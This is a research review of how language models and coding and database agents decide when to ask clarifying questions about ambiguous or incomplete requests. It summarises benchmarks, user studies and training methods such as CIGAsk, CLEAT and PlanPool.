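Tests that contain only flawed requests can also mislead people choosing between models. *MMPCBench* includes a check on 639 pairs of flawed and valid inputs. The largest Qwen3-VL model flagged 59% of the flawed inputs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged only 40%. But Qwen also wrongly flagged 19% of the valid inputs, compared with 1.6% for Claude. Their selectivity was almost the same, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.38 for Claude. By the d′ measure, Claude was clearly better at telling flawed inputs from valid ones (about 1.9 against 1.1).

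### People check the answer less carefully

Even a well-chosen question can have a drawback, because it changes how people treat the answer that follows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. The assistant gave half the people a recommendation straight away and first asked the other half two questions about their preferences.

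The researchers had prepared the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person saw contained a mistake that broke a requirement listed on the screen. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves. The faulty recommendation followed their choice but was for a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

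| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted correct recommendations unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted faulty recommendations unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions also felt the assistant understood their needs better and felt less need to double-check its work. Their general trust in it was not measurably higher.

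With the questions, more people accepted correct recommendations without asking for changes, but more people also accepted faulty ones. The acceptance rate was 22 percentage points higher for correct recommendations than for faulty ones when no questions were asked, and 24 points higher when they were. People therefore told good recommendations from bad ones about equally well in both cases, but the questions lowered their threshold for accepting one.

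Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, it had to guess people's preferences, and the experiment picked these guesses at random. People in this group asked for changes for reasons of taste in 19% of cases, compared with 11% among people who had answered questions. Some of them may therefore have rejected a faulty recommendation for reasons unrelated to the fault. People who had answered questions identified the planted mistake less often (30% against 38%), but that difference could be due to chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that questions increase acceptance than that they cause people to miss mistakes.

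Among people who had answered questions, 60% accepted a faulty recommendation when the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, such as the installation of the lock, compared with 43% when it concerned a part of the decision that hadn't come up. They also identified the mistake less often when it was related to one of the questions (23% against 37%).

Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may feel that the installation is settled once they have discussed it, or they may read the recommendation less critically because they see that it reflects their choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the parts that people had discussed were also the parts that matched their choices. In either case, a developer could have the assistant recheck the user's requirements on the points it asked about before it answers.

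The participants weren't choosing real apartments, and people might check more carefully if they were. The questions were also unusually good. The researchers selected each one from three candidates, and participants rated them at nearly 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Only 17% agreed that answering them was extra effort. A model that has to ask every time will sometimes have nothing useful to ask, and this experiment didn't test how people would react to that.

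### Acting first, or writing a fuller request

People don't always ask for clarification when an instruction is ambiguous. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied 100 typed conversations between pairs playing a building game in Minecraft. One player, the architect, could see the target structure but couldn't build, and the other, the builder, had to construct it from the architect's instructions.

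Most of the conversations contained at least one clarifying question, often about a missing detail such as the colour of a block. But people almost never asked what an ambiguous word referred to. Of the 40 ambiguous references the researchers identified, only one came close to being the subject of a later question. Many were harmless, since a builder who reads "that's perfect" doesn't need to know exactly what "that" means. In other cases, the builder guessed, placed some blocks and then asked a question such as "like that?"

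Guessing sometimes caused extra work. One architect told a builder to put blocks on each side of "the previous one", and the builder guessed the wrong block and had to redo the work. A language model given the same conversation up to that point asked which of two blocks the architect meant.

The prompt required the models to include a question if an instruction might be unclear, but they still missed most of the ambiguous references. The best model, Llama 3.3, asked a relevant question about 5 of the 16 ambiguous references to objects or positions in the game, while the human builders asked about none. Llama 3.3 asked 383 questions across all the points tested. The models were old or small, and one person judged whether the questions were relevant, so the exact counts matter less than the difference in approach.

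The builders' approach works because a misplaced block takes seconds to move. It would work poorly for an ambiguous instruction to delete files, where a wrong guess may be impossible to undo. Requiring a question every time wastes the user's time in cases like the first, where a quick attempt followed by "like that?" would often be better.

Users can also avoid the exchange by putting more into their first message. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three versions of the same request to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok: a short raw prompt, a version rewritten with a checklist, and the raw prompt with an instruction to ask questions first, usually exactly three. The checklist covered the model's role or rules, the context, and the format of the answer. For each version, the study counted turns (a user's message and the model's reply) and tokens (the fragments of text that models process).

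| Prompt | Average quality, out of 8 | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Questions first | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompts produced the best answers on average, and did so in a single turn, but they also added many details the model couldn't have known. "Plan a vacation in Europe" became a request for a seven-day trip for two adults, with a budget of about $2,500, vegetarian food and no driving. "Generate code for user input" became a request for a Python program that checks for palindromes. The comparison therefore shows that stating what you want is valuable, but not that a checklist would help someone who hasn't yet thought about a budget. That person might benefit more from being asked.

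The results also varied by model. Claude did slightly better with questions than with the checklist (7.38 against 7.25). Grok scored 5.50 with questions, barely above its 5.38 for raw prompts. Ghosh reports that Grok's questions were often relevant but its final answers sometimes strayed from the task. Relevant questions like those would have earned full marks in the flawed-image study.

These differences are rough, because each type of prompt had only 24 answers and the people who ran the study scored them. Counting turns also favours the raw prompts, which took one turn each because the researchers never followed up a weak answer. A real user would often have to send a correction. An instruction to ask first adds a turn almost by definition, and researchers would have to continue every conversation until the user had an answer worth keeping to find out whether it saves turns later.

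## Ambiguous questions: recognising the gap, asking about it, and asking the right thing

Researchers have tested separately whether models notice ambiguity, ask about it and choose a useful question, and models that do well at one often do badly at another. A model can notice that a request is ambiguous and still answer without asking, or it can ask about something that makes no difference.

### Judging a question and answering it

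Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, took 1,000 short factual questions from AmbigQA, a collection of questions that people have labelled as clear or ambiguous. A question like "Who played Annie?" counts as ambiguous because different actresses played the part in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. In the sample, 575 questions were ambiguous. Ten models answered every question and, in a separate test, judged whether it was ambiguous. The table gives the results for six of the models.

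| | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked when answering ambiguous questions | Asked when answering clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
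| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

When told to judge whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous ones. No model asked for clarification on more than 4.9% of those same questions when told to answer them. Su and Cardie conclude that models often recognise that a question is ambiguous but don't show it.

The same eight models also called 41% to 68% of the clear questions ambiguous, so "knowing" overstates how well they recognised ambiguity. Across all ten models, selectivity averaged only 0.12, and Qwen2.5-14B barely distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o flagged 80% of the ambiguous questions and GPT-4 only 15%, but their sensitivity was nearly the same (d′ of 0.55 and 0.53), so they differed mainly in how readily they called any question ambiguous.

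The judging prompt may have encouraged false alarms. It counted a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of many short questions. AmbigQA also contains more specific versions of its ambiguous questions, each with a single meaning, and GPT-4.1 labelled 52% of those ambiguous.

The evidence for "not showing" has weaknesses too. A judge model recorded whether each reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, so a reply that named all three Annies would count as a plain answer, although it handles the ambiguity well. The models had also been told to answer directly, which may have discouraged questions. Still, rates this low show that the models didn't habitually ask for clarification. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked the most, but it did so about as often on clear questions as on ambiguous ones.

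In another version of the test, the models also received Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. The passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. On ambiguous questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate of asking fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. Su and Cardie suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question could be answered.

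They also conclude that the passages did little to help models judge ambiguity, since the models didn't recognise ambiguous questions any more reliably. But most models raised far fewer false alarms on clear questions. Selectivity rose in nine of the ten models, and the average rose from 0.12 to 0.21. So the passages helped models tell clear questions from ambiguous ones, while making them less likely to ask about either.

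Su and Cardie attribute the gap between judging whether a question is ambiguous and asking about it to the rewards used in training. Developers commonly have people rate a model's replies, then train the model to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. A direct answer looks useful immediately, whereas a clarifying question delays the help, so raters may prefer the answer. Training would then favour answering even when the model could have recognised the ambiguity.

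This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because Su and Cardie didn't compare models before and after such training, or models trained on different ratings. Later experiments that rewarded models for good questions show that training can make them ask much more often, but they don't establish why earlier models asked so little.

### Newer models ask more, at least when the gap is obvious

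The newest model in that table, GPT-4.1, came out in April 2025. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models, including several released later that year. One part of the benchmark contains 500 requests for advice, each missing crucial information. In one, a traveller with a budget of $100 a day asks where to find authentic local food but doesn't name the city.

A judge model started each reply at 10 points and deducted points, including 4 if the reply's questions missed the most important gap. The scores therefore reflect both whether the tested model asked questions and how good they were, so a score of 60% doesn't mean that it asked questions in response to 60% of the requests.

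The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%. Four of the newest did much better:

- GPT-5 with extended thinking scored 81.4%;
- Grok 4 scored 78.3%;
- GPT-5 without extended thinking scored 77.9%;
- Claude Opus 4.1 scored 62.2%.

The change was sometimes abrupt. OpenAI's o3, which scored 4.3%, was released in April 2025, less than four months before GPT-5. Anthropic's June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.1%, and its October 2024 version scored 66.9%. General ability can't easily explain such jumps, since o3 was strong enough at reasoning to serve as the study's judge. A change in what the developers trained the models to do seems more likely.

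These scores don't show that the newer models ask only when they need to, because every request was incomplete. Sturgeon and colleagues also told the model that wrote the requests to make the missing information "extremely obvious". By contrast, three models from 2026 seldom asked about Zhang and colleagues' vaguer requests, described earlier. One difference is that a model can attempt "Help me work on this article", but it can't recommend a restaurant in an unnamed city.

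The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also unusually sensitive to its prompt. Almost any addition lowered its score, including a request to act as a helpful assistant or a limit on the length of the reply, neither of which mentions questions. A developer who added a word limit for unrelated reasons could therefore have unintentionally made the model ask fewer questions.

To check whether this was typical, Sturgeon and colleagues later tested nine models from 2026 with different system prompts. One told the model to support the user's autonomy, and another told it to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. On 100 of the incomplete requests, every model got a higher asking score with the autonomy prompt. The difference ranged from 5.0 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22.2 for Claude Opus 4.8, and averaged 12.9.

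They report only this difference for asking, not the score under each prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well the 2026 models ask by default. It does suggest the older Claude model was unusual. Telling the 2026 models to be "helpful, accurate, and respectful" changed their average score across all six behaviours in the benchmark by at most 3.9 points.

### One missing fact

A model that recognises a question as ambiguous may still misidentify what is missing. In the AmbigQA study, models attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to scope much less often. "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is ambiguous in scope, because the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battlefield. A model could notice that the question is ambiguous and still ask which war the user means, which wouldn't help.

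It can be hard to say which question is best when someone wants travel advice. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, therefore used logic, planning and maths problems in which the right question can be worked out exactly. Here is their simplest example:

Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many does she have now?

If x₀ is the number she started with, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left, then y = x₀ − x₁. The problem gives x₁ = 1 but not x₀. The model can ask for x₀, ask for x₁ or ask nothing. The correct choice is to ask for x₀, because y can't be calculated without it.

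More generally, a problem consists of variables, rules that connect them, the values already known and a target to work out.

- The problem is underspecified if the rules and known values don't determine the target.
- A set of variables is *sufficient* if learning their values would determine it.
- QuestBench's incomplete problems are those whose smallest sufficient set contains exactly one variable, so one good question is enough.

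A problem missing three facts becomes a problem missing one fact after two good questions, so a model that can't find the last missing fact will also fail on problems missing several.

The planning problems involve stacks of blocks. Suppose the goal is to put block B on block A in as few moves as possible, and the description leaves open whether block D is sitting on B. If it is, D has to be moved first, so the model should ask about D. In other planning problems, the unknown facts wouldn't change the shortest plan, so the model should ask nothing. In the logic problems, the model has to find the one fact about an imaginary person called Alice that would settle whether she has some other property.

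Li, Kim and Wang tried three kinds of prompt on most models: a plain one, one that told the model to reason step by step, and one with four worked examples. The step-by-step prompt is a kind of reminder prompt.

| | Plain | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planning** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 34.0% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 16.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 19.8% | 21.3% | 18.8% |
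| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 46.2% | 19.3% |
| **Logic** | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 36.8% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 31.6% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1% | 29.2% | 26.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 34.6% | 38.4% |

On planning, both additions helped Claude and hurt GPT-4o. With 7,500 planning problems, these differences are far too large to be chance. Reasoning step by step made GPT-4o worse at planning but better at logic. An instruction to reason step by step did little for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, perhaps because it already generated thinking before it answered.

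On school maths word problems, the best score with each kind of prompt was above 90%. These problems offered three or four choices on average, compared with 38 in logic and 46 in planning, so they were much easier to get right.

Li, Kim and Wang conclude that being able to solve a complete problem isn't enough for a model to choose the right question when a fact is missing. To test whether models chose bad questions because they couldn't solve the problems at all, they restored the missing fact and kept only the problems that a model could then solve. GPT-4o's score for choosing the right question rose from 24.5% to 33.4% on planning but stayed at 27.4% on logic.

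The planning result supports this better than the logic result. The check kept a logic problem in the sample if the model got at least one version of it right. The restored problems had only two possible answers, true and false, so a model that guessed would often have passed. GPT-4o passed on all 1,150 logic problems, so the check removed none of them.

All these results come from models of 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly at logic and planning since then. A conventional program that searched up to ten steps deep for the missing fact chose correctly on 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems, and a current model that can write and run code might do the same. The lesson about prompts is more likely to last. An instruction to reason first may make a model's questions worse, so developers need to test it on the model they intend to use.

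### Rewarding a model for useful questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) argue in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that prompting is insufficient because models either ask about everything or ask questions too vague to help. They developed CIGAsk, a training method that rewards a model for asking good questions, and used it mainly on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

Their main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In one example, the user asks for the "operating loss carryforward amount", but the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. A prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user replied that the question was about the operating loss carryforward, and the model then gave a wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant. The simulated user said 2019, and the model gave the correct figure.

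During training, the model has many practice conversations with a simulated user who knows what the question really means. Each conversation earns a reward, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For a conversation with one question, the reward is:

reward = F + 0.3 × IG + B

F measures how closely the words of the final answer match the correct answer. The other two terms concern the questions.

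**IG, the information gain, rewards useful questions.** It comes from a frozen copy of the model, whose weights don't change during training:

1. The model asks its question and the simulated user replies.
2. The frozen copy calculates how probable the correct answer is, given the conversation so far.
3. The training program removes the user's reply and has the frozen copy calculate the probability again.
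4. IG is the logarithm of the first probability minus the logarithm of the second.

In a made-up example, the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct figure from 20% to 80%. IG is then log 0.8 − log 0.2, or about 1.39, which adds 0.42 to the reward. A reply that only repeats the original question barely changes the probability, so it adds almost nothing to the reward.

The copy has to be frozen because the model would otherwise score its own questions by a standard that changed during training. When Li, Wu and Meng used the model being trained instead, the final answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

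**B, the ambiguity bonus, rewards asking at the right time.** It depends on whether people had labelled the question ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

With these values, asking earns a higher average bonus than not asking whenever the probability p that a question is ambiguous is above one third. Asking earns 0.3p − 0.3(1 − p) on average, and not asking earns −0.3p. If correctly staying silent earned +0.3 instead of 0, the threshold would be one half. The lower threshold favours asking, which means more needless clarifying questions but fewer missed ambiguities.

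The next table compares CIGAsk with three prompting methods and two simpler kinds of training, all using the same model on 1,952 questions.

| Method | Answer score, out of 1 | Asked on ambiguous questions | Asked on clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompted to ask every time | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompted to choose whether to ask | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
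| Trained to imitate example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| CIGAsk, with all three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The model that could choose whether to ask for clarification did so more often when questions were clear than when they were ambiguous, while CIGAsk's selectivity was 0.61. But much of CIGAsk's lead in answer quality is unrelated to clarification. Training it to imitate example conversations raised its score from 0.312 to 0.581, although it never asked a question afterwards. This training probably taught it to read the tables better and to give short answers in the expected form, which matters because the score depends on matching words. The two rewards for questions produced the final gain, from 0.683 to 0.795, which is much smaller than the gap between CIGAsk and the prompted models.

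The two rewards had different effects. Without the bonus, the model asked clarifying questions for only 17.1% of ambiguous questions. Without the information-gain reward, it still asked them for 76.3%, but its answer score in conversations where it asked fell from 0.768 to 0.700.

Even CIGAsk asked many needless questions. Only about 16% of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous, so in a thousand questions the model would make about 140 needed requests for clarification and about 220 needless ones. The same training worked better on another small model, Gemma-2-9B, which asked for clarification on 81.3% of ambiguous questions and 3.1% of clear ones. These figures come from single training runs, so another run might give somewhat different results.

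CIGAsk also needs people to label each training question as clear or ambiguous. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) proposes getting the labels from disagreements between models instead. Several models answer the same question, and a program groups answers that mean the same thing. The disagreement is the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. It is zero when all the answers agree. If three of five models named one Annie and two named another, it would be about 0.67, above CLAIM's threshold of 0.45 for treating a question as needing clarification.

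Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of ambiguity. Models can give different answers to a clear question because it is difficult, or the same answer to an ambiguous one because they make the same unwarranted assumption. Yang and colleagues therefore have another model judge whether the question itself is ambiguous, and a further model decide the cases where the two methods conflict.

### Were the prompted models given a fair chance?

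The CIGAsk study's comparison with prompting is weak. One model asked every time because its prompt was a fixed template that required it to ask first, so its 100% rate doesn't measure when a prompted model would choose to ask. Only one of the three prompts left that choice to the model.

The system prompt Li, Wu and Meng print for training and evaluation is also very short. It lists the available actions and ends, "First THINK, then CLARIFY if ambiguous, then ANSWER." It doesn't explain what makes a question about a financial table ambiguous or give an example. A developer could easily add that tables often cover several years and that the model should check which year the user means.

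The simulated user also made vague questions less productive, because it was instructed to push back if asked for "more details" and not to volunteer information. A real person asked for more context might well have supplied the missing detail, for example by replying, "Sorry, I meant 2019."

*CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared training against a wider range of prompts. Its method rewards a question according to how much it improves the result of the task, which can differ from how much it reveals. Suppose a travel assistant has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but wouldn't help choose a flight, whereas asking when they need to arrive could settle the choice.

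CLEAT measures this difference by running the same conversation several times from the same point. In some runs the model first asks a particular question, and in the others it continues as it normally would. The value of the question is:

g = Q − V

Q is the average result after asking the added question, and V is the average result without it. The model can still ask its own questions in the second case, so the added question gets credit only for what it contributes beyond them. A small additional program learns to predict g, and after training it adds a question only when the predicted g is positive.

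One of the tests, IN3, mixes vague instructions with complete ones. A model decides correctly if it asks for clarification before answering a vague instruction and answers a complete one without asking. All the methods in this table used Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model than the one in the CIGAsk study.

| Method | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 65.7% |
| Prompt to assess first whether the request is complete | 69.1% |
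| Best of five prompting methods | 71.6% |
| Menu of possible questions, without training | 66.2% |
| Training on the results of tasks alone | 66.1% |
| Training on example conversations | 77.5% |
| CLEAT | 84.0% |

The prompts here were better than CIGAsk's. One told the model to check whether it had enough information, and the best one let it learn from written feedback on earlier attempts, but both helped only a little. The menu came from asking a model to list specific missing pieces of information, much as a reminder prompt might. Offering this menu to the untrained model barely changed its decisions.

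CLEAT did much better than any of the prompts, but six other training methods scored between 66.1% and 68.2%, slightly below every prompting method except the default prompt. Three of those six reward questions for the information they bring in. The benefit of training therefore depends on which behaviour it rewards and how well the method measures that behaviour.

CLEAT asked on 85.6% of the vague instructions. Its accuracy over all instructions was slightly lower, at 83.95%, so it must have asked needlessly on more than 16% of the complete ones.

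It was also better at deciding to ask than at getting everything it needed. On IN3, it resolved 67.6% of the missing details, weighted by importance, compared with 54.3% for the default prompt. On another set of problems with missing information, it resolved every gap in only 34.9% of cases. It answered 48.4% of the problems in that set correctly, about 3 percentage points more than the best prompting method.

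These experiments don't show how well a larger model would do with a carefully written prompt. Huang, Zhang and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model without additional training, and it made 70.1% of decisions correctly. But they used only the default prompt, and the model is still small compared with the leading commercial ones.

The earlier work on proactive information gathering, which used writing tasks with hidden requirements, included a stronger prompted model, GPT-4o. Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks, giving each question a reward of 1 if answering it required any of the hidden information and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o wrote the final draft whichever model had asked the questions, so differences in the results came from the questions and the answers they produced.

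The trained model's questions led to an average score of 0.65, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o's questions and 0.50 for the untrained Qwen model's. Human annotators also preferred the trained model's questions. Training on example conversations reduced GPT-4o's score to 0.47 and Qwen's to 0.46, although the same approach had raised the share of correct decisions on IN3.

Since the hidden information was always the recommended procedure and the output requirements, a model could earn rewards by learning to ask about those two things every time. That would be useful, but a developer who knows what a product's users tend to leave out can put the same advice in a prompt. A fair test would be to prompt the untrained model to ask about both, then measure how much of the trained model's lead remained.

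## Coding and database agents given incomplete instructions

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, so it can read files, run programs and change things, sometimes over dozens of steps. Users can often tell from a chatbot's reply that it misunderstood the question, but an agent may work for much longer before anyone checks. If the instructions left something out, all of that work may rest on a wrong guess. An agent can also look some things up, so a good one asks only about the gaps that its tools can't fill.

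### Five hundred shortened bug reports

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. People had checked that each report contained enough information for an expert to solve the problem, and each comes with tests that show whether a fix works.

GPT-4o then wrote a short version of every report, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out so much detail that a coding agent couldn't solve it. A typical summary kept about 16% of the original's words and 3% of its specific names. One describes a method failing with a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method.

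The agents worked in three settings:

- **Full.** The agent gets the original report and the developers' discussion of it, and can't ask questions.
- **Hidden.** The agent gets only the summary and can't ask questions.
- **Interaction.** The agent gets the summary and has to question a simulated user, also GPT-4o, that holds the full report, the discussion and a list of the files that need changing. If these don't contain the answer, the simulated user replies that it doesn't have that information.

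All six models solved significantly more problems when they asked questions than when they didn't, and the largest improvement was 74%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many problems as it did with the full reports. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, Deepseek-v2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

These percentages are shares of the full-report score, part of which the agents would have earned without asking anything. Suppose a model solves 40 problems in a hundred from the summaries and 70 from the full reports. If asking questions raises its score to 62, it has reached 89% of the full-report score but recovered only 73% of the gap between the two scores. One passage in the paper describes the 80% as a share of this gap, which would be a larger improvement. The percentages also don't show how few problems the weakest model solved. Llama solved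 only about 5% even with questions.

The prompt in the interaction setting required the agent to ask questions and told it that the user had "some hidden details that are helpful". Qwen 3 Coder still often skipped the questions until the researchers added an opening phase in which it could write only questions. Because the prompt revealed that information was missing, the experiment shows how much the answers help once an agent has asked, but gives little evidence about whether the agent would have recognized the need to ask.

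The models also differed in what they asked. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. Given the summary about the failing method, Claude Sonnet 3.5 asked which method it was, and the simulated user named it. Deepseek-v2 and Qwen 3 Coder asked questions immediately, including some about details that were in the code. Llama asked vague questions, such as whether there were any known workarounds, and learned little from the answers. Qwen asked about six questions per problem and Claude Sonnet 4 about four, but both gained a similar amount of information by the paper's measure.

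Some agents also asked which files to change, information that the full report didn't necessarily include. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it obtained this information and 38% of those where it didn't. The model chose when to ask, though, so the two groups of problems may have differed in other ways.

### Three levels of encouragement

In a second experiment, each agent received either a full report or a summary, at random, and could decide for itself whether to ask. The researchers could therefore measure needless questions as well as missed ones. They tried three reminder prompts:

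- *neutral*, which told the agent to ask if anything was unclear and otherwise to go ahead without unnecessary questions;
- *moderate*, which told it to check for missing details first and to skip questions only when "absolutely sure" that it had everything;
- *strong*, which told it that success depended on having all the details and that even minor ambiguities could matter.

The table gives the missed-question rate followed by the needless-question rate.

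| | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% / 46% | 9% / 95% | 6% / 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% / 8% | 42% / 10% | 18% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% / 0% | 9% / 24% | 10% / 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% / 0% | 90% / 2% | 66% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 31% / 30% | 83% / 8% | 94% / 4% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

Llama asked more questions about both the summaries and the full reports when the prompt changed from neutral to moderate. Its missed-question rate on the summaries fell from 57% to 9%, but the share of full reports it asked about rose from 46% to 95%. Its accuracy was no better than chance, at 48% before and 47% after, and its selectivity was slightly below zero both times. A developer who had tested only the summaries would have considered the problem nearly solved.

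With Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, the moderate prompt changed almost nothing, but the strong one reduced both kinds of error and raised accuracy from 74% to 89%. Moving the threshold for asking can't reduce both errors by itself, and sensitivity, d′, rose from about 1.5 under the moderate prompt to 2.8 under the strong one. So a reminder can make a model more selective about when it asks, although most of the prompts described so far mainly changed how often models asked.

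The same wording didn't work for the other models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was most accurate, at 84%, with moderate encouragement to ask questions. Under the strong prompt it asked more needless questions without catching more gaps, and its accuracy fell to 76%. Deepseek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 51%. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call this counterintuitive but don't explain it. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, though it had asked many useful questions when the first experiment required it to.

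The comparison between the two Sonnet models isn't entirely fair, because Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder used a newer version of the agent software, with updated prompts and more steps. The task was also easier than it sounds, because a model could have told the detailed full reports from the short, abstract summaries by length alone. The researchers found that real reports people had marked as incomplete contained more code, error messages, links and half-finished sentences than their summaries did, which makes gaps in real reports harder to spot.

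When applying these results to real work, it also matters that the simulated user was cooperative, as Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge, and that they counted only questions from an agent's first three turns. An agent that found a gap later, while reading the code, would have counted as failing to ask.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are surely out of date. But *CONTRA* (October 2026), a study of four coding agents, reports that models still often fail to ask necessary questions when a method leaves them to decide whether to ask.

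### Quotas and abandoned questions

A developer whose agent asks too few questions could require it to ask more. Li, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Correctness* with an agent that translates English requests into SQL, a language for querying databases. Claude Opus 4.8 played both the agent and the simulated user.

Their main set contained 171 requests, with an average of 3.6 listed points left open per request. They kept only requests the agent could handle once it knew the answer to every listed point, so a wrong query usually meant that some information was missing.

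| | Correct queries | Questions per request |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction | 22.8% | 0 |
| Free to ask | 74.3% | 2.3 |
| Quota of two | 64.9% | about 2 |
| Quota of ten | 88.9% | 9.5 |

They also tried quotas of four and six. Accuracy rose with the quota, but the later questions were less useful. With a quota of ten, the agent asked an average of 4.8 questions about the listed points, 2.9 about things that didn't matter and 1.8 that the user couldn't answer, so about half the questions were of little use. Some of the 4.8 must also have been repeats, since there were only 3.6 listed points per request.

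The agent did worse with a small quota than with no quota, although it asked about the same number of questions in both cases. One likely reason is that an agent without a quota can ask one question about a simple request and four about a complicated one.

The free agent's system prompt told it twice, in capital letters, to work out the user's intent by asking, and warned that a wrong query would lose the company a million dollars and get the agent fired. The agent still asked about only 74% of the listed points. Giving it all the information about the database at the start reduced its questions to 2.0 per request and its accuracy to 69.6%. Similarly, in the earlier experiment on factual questions, models that received Wikipedia passages asked for clarification less often.

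One prompt told the agent to write a ranked list of questions and then ask them. The agent planned an average of 4.1 questions but asked only 3.3. Li, Gong and colleagues read through its work and found that it often became confident after a few answers and started writing the query. The remaining questions dropped out of its reasoning, though it hadn't decided they were irrelevant. So an agent can notice that information is missing, plan to ask for it, and still guess.

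Their remedy, PlanPool, moves the list out of the conversation and into a separate program. The agent can ask the next question, delete one or add one, but the program won't accept a query until the list is empty. In one example, a user wants a ranking of museum artifacts that need urgent care:

1. The agent lists five questions, starting with which score to rank by. The user chooses the Conservation Priority Index.
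2. The agent deletes a question about environmental risk, which mattered only for a different score.
3. It asks whether an existing column already contains the index. The user says no, and explains that the index combines four other values.
4. It adds a question about the exact formula, which the user supplies.
5. It asks the two questions still on the list and writes a correct query.

The agent didn't know at the start that it would need the formula, so it couldn't have asked for it then, and a fixed checklist would have missed it.

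On the main set, the agent asked about 87.5% of the listed points with PlanPool, up from 80.8% with the planning prompt. Accuracy rose only from 79.5% to 81.3%, and on a second, larger set it fell from 69.8% to 67.1%. The quota of ten still produced the most correct queries on the main set, but with about five more questions per request than PlanPool.

Li, Gong and colleagues argue that accuracy alone is the wrong measure, because an agent can be right by luck. When the agent was free to ask questions, it wrote more than half of its correct queries without asking about every listed point. Whether that is a fault depends on the stakes. A user who gets the right table after two questions may be happy, but someone who relies on the agent every day will eventually get a wrong table that looks just as good. The tests included no complete requests, so they don't show how often PlanPool asks needless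 questions.

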